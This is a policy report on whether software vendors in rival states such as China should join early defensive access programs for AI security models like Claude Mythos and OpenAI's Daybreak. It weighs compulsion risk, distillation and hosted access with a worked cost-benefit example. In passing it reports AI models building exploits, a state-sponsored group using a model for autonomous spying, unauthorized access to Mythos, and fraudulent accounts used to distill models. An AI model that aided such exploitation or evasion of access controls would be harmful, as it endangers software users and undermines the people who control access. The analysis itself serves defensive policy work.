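# Foreign vendors and software from rival states in early defensive access to AI security tools

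## How early defensive access works and which vendors it covers

Defender-first access gives selected defenders a powerful AI security model before the public can use it, so that the makers of important software can repair it before attackers have equally good tools. Such a model reads software, finds flaws that an intruder could exploit, and can often write the code to exploit them. Two American AI developers run such programs, OpenAI since February 2026 and Anthropic since April 2026. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the result as a new power center, in which AI companies help decide who gets the best defensive tools.

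Much of the world's software and equipment comes from China or Russia, or depends on people who live there. The US government treats both countries as adversaries, along with Iran and North Korea. This report calls such countries rival states. A foreign vendor is a maker of software or equipment based in a rival state or controlled from one. Most of these vendors are outside the early access programs. It is hard to decide whether they should get the AI tools, reports of the flaws the tools find, or neither. A flaw in a Chinese router endangers households in the US or France that own one, but the company that can fix it answers to the Chinese state.

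### From flaw to repair

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or hardware that lets someone do something the design was meant to prevent, such as reading another user's files. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that takes advantage of the flaw. A patch is a software change that removes the flaw. Until the vendor issues a patch, the flaw is called a zero-day, because the vendor has had zero days' head start on attackers.

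*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a flaw that OpenAI's staff found by using a security model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to examine V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. V8 runs code faster by skipping safety checks it has determined are unnecessary, but in one place it skipped a check that was needed. As a result, a conversion to a whole number could produce an unexpectedly huge value. If a web page used that value as a position in a list, V8 could wrongly assume it was inside the list, and the page could read or overwrite memory belonging to something else. The model also found a second flaw that made it possible to get past the barrier V8 keeps around its own memory.

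OpenAI's researchers validated the findings and reported them privately to Google. Under this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and publishes only after a patch or a deadline. Google fixed the flaw, which is now listed as CVE-2026-15903 in the shared naming system for known flaws. OpenAI then published how the flaw worked.

The last stage is installation, since a patch protects only those who install it. Chrome makes this easy by updating itself. For other software, the lag between a patch's release and its installation has for years run from weeks to months, according to *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, a spring 2026 analysis from Just Security, while AI could cut the time from discovery to attack to minutes or hours. Releasing a patch also makes installation more urgent, because anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the vulnerability.

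Before OpenAI contacted Google, it had done only what an attacker would also have done, which was to search V8 for bugs and build an exploit to check that they were real. A developer cannot easily remove a model's ability to attack software while keeping its ability to defend it. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of its program, attributes its model's hacking ability to general strength in coding and reasoning.

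Developers can control which requests a model will carry out, and for whom. OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced work such as chaining exploits and bypassing logins. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model from which OpenAI built it, completed 1.5%. Neither model was more skilled on every test. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on a test of finding new zero-days and judging their severity, but Sol scored higher on a second test of finding and reporting flaws, and on the standard version of a hard exploit-building test. So a good part of what vetted users gain is a model that refuses fewer of their requests.

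### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Glasswing on April 7, 2026, together with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally. It named eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. All eleven are headquartered in the United States. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, bringing the first group to about 50. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

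Mythos Preview's first results show why defenders needed early access. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. It found another in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Anthropic reported these flaws to the maintainers, who patched them. For many flaws not yet patched, it published only a cryptographic hash, which lets the company prove later what it knew without revealing it now. By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to a company update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Verifying, disclosing and patching flaws now took longer than finding them.

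On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, which it did not name. Many were vendors, and the new group extended the program to power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), partners were selected because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, the company estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

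The harm test takes no account of where a vendor is based. A foreign vendor with enough customers would pass it.

### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber took applications and checked who the applicants were, whereas Glasswing began with a short list of important organizations. OpenAI opened the program in February 2026. By April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the company was scaling it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. In June it was the governance model for Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of security products, and the Daybreak name has since largely replaced the Trusted Access name.

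Since August, OpenAI's Daybreak has had two tiers. Blue offers general models with looser safeguards for defensive work, and Red adds specialized cyber models. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more broadly. Paying for the service does not guarantee access. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks will not prevent all misuse.

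According to an August 2026 copy of the participant terms, a member may let only its own staff use the models and may not share or sell the capability without OpenAI's written consent. The terms also class "assistance to any sanctioned entities" as abuse, but they exempt responsible disclosure that does not enable harm. A researcher who finds a flaw in a sanctioned Chinese firm's product and wants to tell the firm would have to rely on that exemption.

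### Who may join in late 2026

On October 6, Anthropic moved Glasswing members into the top tier of an enlarged Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the program's rules as of early December. The two companies' arrangements now look rather similar.

| Tier | Work it opens up | Who may apply | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected flaws | Organizations and individuals, including open-source maintainers | Identity check, multi-factor login |
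| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, exploit development | Organizations, including government teams | Evidence of past testing work or credentials, background checks, up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organizations | In-depth review together with the US government, up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, patch validation | Individuals, businesses, governments | Identity or organizational review |
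| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Vulnerability research, exploit validation | Businesses | Separate approval for the GPT-6 Cyber model |

The main obstacle for a foreign vendor is the companies' general terms of sale, which apply before any of these forms of access. Anthropic restricts sales because, according to its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), companies under the control of authoritarian states can face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate. The resulting rule covers any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions, RTÉ reported. A Chinese manufacturer therefore cannot gain access through a wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore. The Decoder's headline lists the states chiefly affected: *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

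OpenAI's published restriction is geographic. The company sells access to its models only in listed countries, its products are unavailable in China, and its support staff tell applicants that Daybreak is not available in every region.

Anthropic also applied its concern about compulsion to its security program. In the October version of *Cyber Verification Program*, it told applicants that it considered their legal environment, the risk of diversion and "the risk that access could be compelled." By December it had rewritten the page without that list. The ownership rule is in the general terms of service, so the rewrite alone doesn't make anyone newly eligible. The US government also influences who gets access, by taking part in reviews of the top tier and through export controls, which it used in June 2026 to order a suspension of access to two Anthropic models.

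According to Just Security, Chinese and Russian companies get no early access, and they stay exposed when hackers get comparable tools unless they buy more of their software from companies in the programs. The same is true of their customers abroad, who had no say in the matter.

### Ranking defenders by importance and trust

Steering AI security tools toward defenders is generally called differential access. A detailed framework from 2025, before either program began, offers developers three approaches. Under "Promote Access", they spread low-risk capabilities as widely as they can. Under "Manage Access", they vet users and match the controls to the risk. Under "Deny by Default", they reserve the most dangerous capabilities for a select few. Glasswing in April was close to "Deny by Default", and the tiered programs of late 2026 mostly fit "Manage Access".

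The framework chooses recipients by scoring each defender on criticality and maturity. Criticality is how much depends on the organization, based on its market share, its reach across borders, the essential services that run on its products, and the other suppliers that build on them. Maturity is how safely and quickly it could put the tools to use. Organizations that score high on both, such as the makers of major operating systems, are called "keystone defenders." They come first, along with critical but less mature organizations, such as many energy and water operators, which need extra help. Skilled but less critical groups, such as independent security researchers, come next. Every recipient must also meet a baseline that includes having no history of malicious behavior.

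The scheme treats a vendor's nationality as a factor but does not ban vendors because of it. Developers should consider an organization's location, ownership, suppliers and ties to adversarial countries, because being based or having large operations in such a country may raise the risk of misuse or unwanted access. The companies given as examples of keystone defenders are all American.

The 2025 framework, which focused on other problems, counts a vendor's geopolitical ties under maturity, the same scale that measures its competence. A router maker in a rival state with devices in millions of homes abroad would score near the top on criticality, since an attacker who takes over those routers can watch or redirect the traffic of everyone behind them. Even if its engineers were excellent, its geopolitical ties would lower its maturity score, and it could be put in the same category as a water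 utility with no security staff. Training and support would help the utility, but they wouldn't change who can give the router maker orders, so competence and trust need separate scores.

### What a program can share, and with whom

An early access program can share the tool itself, so that recipients direct the model, or it can share only the findings, such as a report of a particular flaw, or only the patch. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argues that the risk is greatest when users direct the model themselves and much lower when they receive only a specific output, such as a patch or an alert. It has built products on that principle. For instance, approved security firms may use Claude on a customer's systems and hand over only the finished results.

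For foreign vendors, the distinction between findings and patches also matters. A router maker with access to the tool could search for flaws in its competitors' routers, or in anyone's software. A report on a flaw in its own router gives it much less capability, although other products may have the same flaw if it lies in a shared component. But until the devices are patched, anyone who can obtain the report from the vendor can use it to break into routers in millions of homes. A patch carries less risk than either the tool or the report, and for a closed product usually only the vendor can issue one.

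Organisations without access to the tool can already receive its findings. In May 2026 Anthropic began letting Glasswing partners share them with outside security teams, regulators and open-source maintainers, according to Creative Collaboration's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* (2026), a blog's repost of a news story. Partners can also find flaws in a foreign product without its maker's help. Anthropic expected them to test compiled programs whose source code they cannot see, and its current rules allow members to examine their own infrastructure, which may well include foreign routers.

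Recipients differ in what they can do with a warning. A vendor can repair its own product. A maintainer of open-source code, which anyone may read and copy, can publish a repair that people in any country can use, but may be a volunteer without an employer supporting the work. An agency, such as a national computer emergency response team, usually can't repair the software itself but can warn thousands of organizations at once. It may also belong to a government that runs its own hacking operations.

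There are four main positions on what vendors, maintainers and agencies from rival states should get. The first is to exclude them all, on the ground that their governments can obtain whatever they receive. The second is to admit the most important ones, because their users need the repairs as much as anyone else does. The third is a compromise in which trusted defenders would keep the tool, scan foreign-made code with it, and send the vendor only the findings. The fourth is to grade access by country, according to how much the provider's government trusts each state.

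## The case for keeping vendors in rival states out

In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, some of its staff attended a closed-door meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. A representative of a Chinese think tank asked them there for access to the model, and Anthropic refused. The New York Times reported the exchange in May. According to TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, the meeting was a Track 2 dialogue, an unofficial conversation of the kind that often prepares the way for formal talks.

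Outsiders know little about who was behind the request. US officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved it, and officials at the White House National Security Council reacted with alarm. Keegan's *China seeking access to Anthropic’s Mythos model* is more cautious, reporting that Washington saw a potential effort to get the model for the Chinese government. Both accounts describe an inference by US officials.

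The episode is better evidence of official Chinese interest in Mythos than of what a vendor would do with it. The think tank asked for the tool itself and had no products to patch, so Anthropic's refusal didn't prevent any fixes. A manufacturer that wanted to fix its own products would be a harder case.

By June, US officials were suspicious of a company in an allied country. *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy* traces that month's export controls on Anthropic's models to a dispute over SK Telecom, a South Korean carrier to which Anthropic had given Mythos. US officials alleged that the carrier had ties to China. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the controls to a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to the model, though it was unclear which group or how. But Fortune's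 *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), which emphasizes a security bypass that Amazon had found, reports Anthropic's statement that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. In *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (Seth, 2026), Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, gave a broader reason, saying that the curbs were meant to keep infrastructure safe.

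### The reasons that opponents of access give

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, describes a scenario in which a Chinese lab built a model like Mythos Preview first. The Chinese Communist Party would then have been the first to use a system that finds software flaws and chains them together on its own, and could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. Anthropic argues that a government can field a new capability like this "in weeks, not years."

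Anthropic wants the US to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, so that China would match the American models of 2028 only in 2029 or 2030. Defenders in democracies would use that time to fix the vulnerabilities that Chinese state hackers depend on. As evidence that this time is valuable, Anthropic cites Firefox, whose developers used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025.

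Anthropic supports talking to Chinese experts about AI safety, but it expects the talks to go best while the US is far ahead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a similar line in a September essay, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). He wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world," and that slowing AI down globally would require China's cooperation. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt AI governance.

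China Books Review's *Before parity*, an essay written before the May 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, also opposes early cooperation. It cites China's record of espionage and of planting cyberweapons in advance, as well as Anthropic's accusation that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its models for an autonomous spying campaign. On this view, the race to patch "remains secondary to the race by China to close the gap." China would benefit from Glasswing anyway, because its people use the global software that the program repairs.

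The essay and Anthropic disagree about the benefits of an American lead. The essay draws on the history of nuclear weapons to predict that there will be no credible conversation about control until Beijing has comparable capabilities. A long American lead gives defenders time to patch, but it also delays any agreement if that prediction is right.

Neither work says much about vendors. *2028* is about chips, the copying of models and who sets the rules for AI, and it never discusses how a Chinese manufacturer would patch its products. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of holding unquestioned beliefs and ignoring contrary evidence. Even a reader who accepts all of Anthropic's views on the AI race needs a further argument to get from "China should not lead in AI" to "a Chinese router maker should not get help with its routers." That argument has four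 steps:

1. A vendor that gets the tool to repair its own code can use it to search anyone's code.
2. The vendor's state can compel it to share the tool or what the tool finds.
3. A head start helps defenders only while attackers lack an equally good tool.
4. Ending a vendor's access does not recover the methods and findings it has already copied.

### Whose code the tool can search

The tool almost certainly works on other people's code. In May 2026 Google confirmed the first known case of a criminal using a frontier model to find a zero-day, build an exploit and use it, according to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities are the same ones China is*. The flaw let the attacker bypass two-factor login.

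The tool may even work better on other people's code than on the vendor's own. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that language models do best on software resembling their training data, such as popular open-source projects, major browsers and the Linux kernel. A router maker's private code probably resembles that data less. If a model raises many false alarms, misusing it takes skilled people to sort through them, but a large vendor or a state has such people.

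This worry mostly disappears if the vendor gets only findings, because nobody can use a bug report to search a competitor's code.

### What a state can demand

Anthropic argued in 2025 that Chinese companies find it hard to resist their government's legal demands, whatever their employees would prefer. A provider could therefore vet every engineer at a vendor and still not know how the company would respond to a demand from an intelligence service. China's 2021 regulations on managing security vulnerabilities in network products, known as the RMSV, already require vendors to report flaws to the state.

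The Chinese state also has informal influence over technology companies. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, describes weekly meetings to which the country's internet regulator called AI companies' policy staff. Sheehan thinks a company would be self-destructive to release a powerful model without telling the regulator first. The podcast's host, Jordan Schneider, cites the ride-hailing company Didi as a counterexample, because it listed its shares in New York after being told not to. Another guest, Kevin Xu, replies that listing shares is a different matter from releasing a model.

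These examples concern regulators and AI developers. They make it plausible that Beijing could get details of an unpatched flaw from a router maker, but they don't show how often its intelligence services ask for them. Supporters of exclusion can reply that the frequency matters less than the secrecy, because an American provider would probably never learn of the demand. Most of the evidence is also about China. Anthropic bars companies from other rival states too, but its 2025 statement names only China.

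A rival state could force a vendor to hand over bug reports, which is at least as much of a problem as forcing it to hand over the tool, because the state's hackers don't need an AI model to use a bug report. The danger from a report shrinks as owners install the patch, but a vendor with the tool can keep finding new flaws as long as it has access.

### How long the head start lasts

Anthropic's hoped-for lead of 12 to 24 months depends on the US tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese labs from copying American models. In May the company put the actual lead at several months or more. A co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI predicted a Chinese model equal to Mythos before the end of 2026, while IAPS, an American think tank, expected one in February 2027, according to ChinaTalk. By those forecasts, defenders would have eight to ten months from April.

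People disagree about how close Chinese models are to the frontier. According to Sivesind (2026) in *Alert*, GLM-5.2, a free downloadable model that Zhipu released in June, performed in roughly the same range as Claude at targeted bug-finding. Xu argues that Mythos's real advance is carrying out projects that take dozens of steps over hours or weeks, which a bug-finding test would not measure. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Pukar Hamal, who runs an AI security company, doubts that China has the chips and data to compete at the frontier at all.

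According to the shorter forecasts, most of the head start from the first Mythos model had run out by December 2026. Just Security had warned in the spring that restricting the model would only buy time. Exclusion can still help because each stronger model brings a new head start, but defenders would have to use a series of short ones.

An eight-month head start is plenty for a browser that updates itself, but it doesn't help the owners of a router whose maker is outside the program unless someone else finds the flaws and tells the maker. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Schneider suggested that by the time a Chinese lab catches up, the rest of the world may have patched its systems, leaving China with the most unpatched flaws. An American strategist might welcome that, but many of the flaws would be in Chinese products that people in other countries own, so the head start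 protects those people less than it protects Firefox users.

### What a provider cannot take back

Access is easy to end. In June the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull its newest model, a source told Fortune. But the answers users have already saved remain a problem after access ends.

Someone who saves a model's answers can use them to train another model, a technique called distillation. The copier sends the model thousands of carefully chosen questions and trains a cheaper model to produce similar answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs of doing this to Claude. According to The Next Web, the alleged copying involved more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total.

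Those labs copied Claude while Anthropic was barring them, so exclusion does not prevent distillation, but it does make copying harder. An approved vendor would need no fake accounts, and its ordinary work would involve asking how to find and exploit flaws, which is what a copier most wants to learn. Even knowledge about testing can spread capabilities. Sheehan, who favors technical talks with China on safety testing, acknowledges in ChinaTalk that learning to test a model for a dangerous skill may help a lab build that skill.

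Findings are less of a concern here. A few dozen bug reports would teach a lab far less than millions of exchanges. A provider can't recall a report either, but a patch gradually makes the report less useful to an attacker.

### Hosted access to the vendor's own code

A provider might avoid some of these problems by running the tool on the vendor's behalf. *Before parity* proposes a version of this, although it opposes early cooperation. In exchange for Chinese restraint, the US would let an agreed set of important Chinese companies have Anthropic's engineers test their code, under a cap on tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes).

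This would largely prevent vendors from searching other people's code, because the engineers would choose what the model examines. The engineers would still need to check that the code belonged to the vendor. If a flaw were in a shared open-source component, they could tell the component's maintainers first and give the vendor only the eventual patch.

The cap and the vendor's lack of direct contact with the model would also leave little material for distillation. However, hosting is not fully secure. Just Security reported that at least one group had gained unauthorized access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's own vendors.

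The objection that remains under hosted access is compulsion, because the vendor would still receive reports of unpatched flaws in its products and its state could still demand them. Someone who accepts hosted access but rejects direct access must therefore think that the benefit of patching those flaws outweighs the risk that the state uses them first.

Chinese companies might refuse the arrangement anyway, since they would have to show their source code to an American company. According to press reports cited by The Next Web, Anthropic has placed about six engineers inside the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, to adapt Mythos for operations. Sources said the operations could include attacks on networks in China. A Chinese router maker could reasonably ask, as Americans do about Beijing, what would happen to flaws found in its code.

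### Replacing the products instead

Another argument for exclusion is that these products should be removed from use, not repaired. Nikakhtar (2024), in *Nazak Nikakhtar Testimony*, told a US congressional commission on China that Chinese hardware contains backdoors, hidden entry points that let malicious software reach critical systems. Nikakhtar, a trade lawyer who had worked on China at the Commerce Department, added that Beijing uses American dependence on its products against the US. A vendor that built a backdoor on purpose is unlikely to fix it honestly after receiving a bug report.

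In *Does Mythos change cyber risk on Chinese hardware?*, Eoyang, a former US deputy assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, thinks that models like Mythos weaken this case. Eoyang argues that a backdoor is much less likely to stay hidden once customers everywhere can search for it. They could then judge products maker by maker, and broad import bans would raise costs without improving security.

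Schneider, who published the essay, added two objections to it. The first is that a 2027 model might create exploits that a 2026 model cannot find, which matters if customers keep installing Chinese updates. This is a serious problem for repair, because a patch that removes one flaw could introduce another. The second is that even perfectly secure Chinese equipment would leave the US dependent on Chinese factories. Beijing could threaten to cut off supply, and the US could not replace those factories quickly in a war. That is a good reason to build factories elsewhere, but it doesn't affect whether to fix a flaw today.

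Replacing equipment takes years, while attackers may have comparable AI tools within months. Supporters of replacement can answer that owners should start with the most dangerous equipment, such as devices in power grids and phone networks, and isolate the rest until its turn comes. That works for a utility with a security team, but it helps households much less, because they rarely know that their router has a flaw, let alone how to isolate it. Supporters can also argue that every repair makes it easier to put off replacement. But withholding repairs for that reason would leave the equipment's users at risk for the sake of faster replacement. Governments don't have to accept that risk, because they can ban new purchases of a router and still want its maker to patch the ones already in people's homes.

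## The case for including them

The first argument for including foreign vendors is that it helps protect the people who already own their products. A patch protects whoever installs it, regardless of where the company that wrote it is based. If a flaw in a Chinese router lets an attacker read a French family's traffic, the family needs a working update soon, just as it would if the router were American.

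Anthropic's reasoning for Glasswing, as The Next Web summarizes it, is that earlier access means earlier patches. This applies equally to defenders in China and the United States. Usually only the maker of a closed product can patch it, so when a program excludes the maker, the maker's customers abroad wait longer for repairs. Meanwhile, attackers can buy the product, such as a router, and search it for flaws themselves.

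In the spring, the White House opposed plans to expand Mythos access beyond the first group, citing security risks, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). CEPA describes a choice between limiting access to reduce risk and giving it to defenders widely, since attackers will find the tools regardless. It considers the answer far from obvious.

An official who cared only about American households would still want their Chinese-made routers fixed, so the argument from shared protection requires no goodwill toward China. But it doesn't settle whether the vendor should have the tool, because an outsider could find the flaws for the vendor to repair. The answer depends on how much the vendor's users would gain from its having the tool and how much risk that would create for everyone else.

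### A worked example

A simple calculation makes the tradeoff easier to see:

Benefit = devices outside the rival state × share that install the patch × chance that attackers would otherwise exploit the flaw × harm per device

Cost = added chance that someone turns the tool on other products × the resulting harm

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a Chinese router maker has 10 million devices abroad and 30% of them get the patch. Without it, attackers would have a 10% chance of exploiting the flaw, and a break-in costs each owner $50. The benefit is 10,000,000 × 0.3 × 0.1 × $50, or $15 million. Suppose also that if the vendor or its government used the tool against other companies' software, the damage would be $1 billion. The vendor should not get the tool if access raises the chance of such an attack by more than 1.5 percentage points, because the expected damage would then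 exceed the benefit.

If the vendor receives only the findings, outsiders have to search for flaws without its source code. They would probably find fewer, so suppose they deliver 60% of the benefit, or $9 million. The vendor can't use the tool against anyone, so the remaining risk is that its government gets the report and exploits the flaw before owners install the patch.

| Case | Benefit | Damage if it goes wrong | Break-even added chance |
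| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool, as above | $15 million | $1 billion | 1.5% |
| Tool, but 90% of devices install the patch | $45 million | $1 billion | 4.5% |
| Tool, but misuse does ten times the damage | $15 million | $10 billion | 0.15% |
| Findings only, state spies on selected targets | $9 million | $100 million | 9% |
| Findings only, state attacks all 10 million routers | $9 million | $500 million | 1.8% |

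Findings look much safer than the tool if a state would use them for quiet spying, but only slightly safer if it would use them for a mass attack. Even so, giving a vendor the tool has to be better than giving it findings, not just better than giving it nothing. In the example, the tool adds $6 million of benefit over findings, so it is worth giving only if it raises the chance of misuse by less than 0.6 percentage points. The actual threshold is lower, because a vendor with the tool also produces reports that its government can demand. It is hard to see how an American provider could be confident that the added risk is that small for a company it cannot inspect.

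The formula also leaves out a harm that could cancel the benefit. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and in the first case 7 million routers never install it. If the patch raises the chance of a break-in on those routers from 10% to a little over 14%, the extra harm cancels the $15 million benefit. With 90% installation, the chance on the remaining million would have to rise from 10% to 100% to cancel the benefit. American patches carry the same risk. A vendor whose devices update themselves is therefore a far better candidate for any kind of help than one that only posts updates on a website.

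The case for inclusion grows stronger as attackers get better tools of their own, because they become more likely to exploit an unrepaired flaw and access adds less to what a rival state can already do. But a Chinese vendor has little need for an American model once it can use an equally good Chinese one.

### Eoyang's argument about Chinese hardware

Vendors that receive help might not make the repairs. In a July 2026 essay arguing that backdoors are now harder to hide, Eoyang gives a reason to think that many would.

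Security officials have feared that China plants backdoors and that the state can use its manufacturers' superior knowledge of their products to find a way in later. Eoyang replies that this knowledge is less of an advantage when a model can find flaws in almost anything. A government could still pressure a company to leave a hole open, but once customers found it, a company that refused to close it would lose their trust for good. Eoyang therefore expects buyers to care less about whether a product has flaws, since every product does, and more about what its maker does when someone reports one.

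On this view, China has to change too. Eoyang criticizes it for requiring companies to tell the government about flaws first and for discouraging a robust cybersecurity ecosystem. Customers in India or Europe will find flaws themselves and will want to see an open process for fixing them.

This pressure should work on a manufacturer that sells to phone companies, which can scan a product and threaten to switch. It will work less well on one that sells cheap routers to households. Eoyang's premise also makes exclusion look riskier. If anyone with a good model can search a Chinese router for flaws, criminals can too, and they may be using better tools than the engineers who have to fix it.

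Helping a vendor does no good unless customers accept its updates, so Schneider's objection about future models matters here. Scanning each update first would not fully answer the objection, but customers who refuse updates keep flaws that criminals already know how to exploit. Those flaws are probably the greater danger for a household, though a military base might reasonably decide otherwise.

Schneider's other objection, about depending on Chinese factories, is mostly a defense of import bans. Many of these bans also serve as industrial policy, and Schneider thinks the powers of the US communications and export regulators protect strategic industries better than tariffs or subsidies do. Eoyang agrees that a more diverse supply chain has benefits but wants officials to specify when security is the reason for a ban.

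### The Chinese complaint

The best-known Chinese objection to exclusion comes from Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360 Security Technology and a member of China's top political advisory body. In a June speech in Beijing, he warned of "one-way transparency" if American organizations could scan software and critical systems with models like Mythos while Chinese companies had nothing comparable (AsiaOne, *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) quotes a blunter version of the warning, that American organizations can scan your vulnerabilities while you don't even qualify for a glimpse of the model.

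In the same speech, Zhou Hongyi also introduced a rival product, which 360 calls China's version of Mythos. His commercial interest doesn't make the complaint wrong, but it explains why he asked for a Chinese equivalent and not for membership in Glasswing.

In April, China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC made a complaint closer to vendors' interests. In a passage translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, they wrote that Glasswing members can quickly get details of flaws and prepare fixes, while Chinese vendors, "completely excluded" from the program, must investigate and patch on their own. Chinese systems would therefore stay exposed for longer. The analysts worried most about banks, power companies, government services and hospitals.

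Their main example, the open-source software and general-purpose operating systems that these sectors use, is weaker than it looks, because Chinese users can usually install the patch when Glasswing members repair such software. The complaint is stronger for software that Chinese companies write themselves, and for products in which they have modified an open-source component and so must adapt the repair to their own version.

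Not all Chinese commentators objected to the limited release. An anonymous security researcher told a Chinese technology outlet that it made sense for big companies to examine their own systems first, because Mythos would let people with little skill carry out attacks.

In September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber in a signed article as a serious risk to the country's critical infrastructure. Stan (2026) notes in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* that Chen gave no example of an attack. A month earlier, Stan (2026) reported in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that Chinese officials privately feared the US could turn a model they cannot access into an offensive weapon.

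A social media account that often signals official Chinese thinking set out terms for talks in August. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), it wanted all parties to jointly distinguish "genuine security threats" from mere technological competition. It also demanded proof that American AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. A flaw in a router used in dozens of countries ought to count as a security threat under any such distinction, although the account was writing about AI in general and proposed nothing about vendors.

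### Would China exclude Western vendors in return?

Supporters of inclusion can argue that exclusion invites retaliation. Western software runs in Chinese offices and factories, and Chinese models will find flaws in it. If American programs exclude Chinese vendors, a Chinese program could cite that as a precedent for excluding Microsoft or Cisco.

Something like this has begun in China. When 360 announced its tools, it also started Rock Shield, a program with Chinese chip, operating system and cloud companies. The program offers AI security tools first to suppliers of homegrown technology and operators of critical infrastructure, according to TMTPost's *周鸿祎：AI对网络安全形成降维打击，360发布“中国版Mythos”* (2026). In July ChinaTalk cited a Reuters report that Chinese authorities had discussed limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. *The China Clause* (Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic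 has told prospective shareholders that Beijing might respond to US restrictions by limiting access to American models. Anthropic would lose customers as a result, which is a different problem from Western vendors missing out on bug reports.

The best reply is that China would favor its own organizations anyway. Sheehan expects that if a Chinese lab suddenly reached Mythos's level, government systems and critical infrastructure would get the model first, followed by companies. Xu doubts China would copy Glasswing, but thinks a government agency would start any such program and approve the access list, with ministries, the power grid and oil companies near the top. Neither suggests the list would depend on how Anthropic treats Chinese router makers.

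In July, ChinaTalk's staff also published their own odds of a restricted or secret Chinese release. Three writers put the combined chance at 55%, 65% and 80%, and a fourth thought secrecy was the most likely outcome. In their fictional account of a restricted release, China's Ministry of State Security spends the period of exclusive access looking for flaws to exploit overseas. A state with that plan would not drop it just because an American company had given a few Chinese manufacturers early access.

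The reply largely refutes the claim that inclusion would prevent a closed Chinese program. It doesn't refute the smaller claim that Western vendors will one day want reports from Chinese tools, and will have a better case for getting them if Chinese vendors already receive reports from Western tools. Sending findings would be enough to set that precedent.

### Would one-sided exposure make conflict more likely?

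According to the stability argument, a state that believes its rival can see into its power grid, while it cannot see into the rival's, has reason to rush its own tools into use. It may also plant malicious software in the rival's networks as insurance, and may mistake an ordinary outage for the start of an attack. Repairing Chinese products would reduce that exposure and some of the fear it causes.

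Zhou Hongyi wants a different remedy. According to Shen, the speech compared Mythos to a nuclear weapon and called for a Chinese equivalent that would give the country "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability." The comparison is poor. A nuclear arsenal deters because the other side knows it exists and cannot easily remove it. But a secret flaw loses much of its value once the target learns of it and installs a patch, so a state that shows its rival which flaws it could exploit helps the rival fix them.

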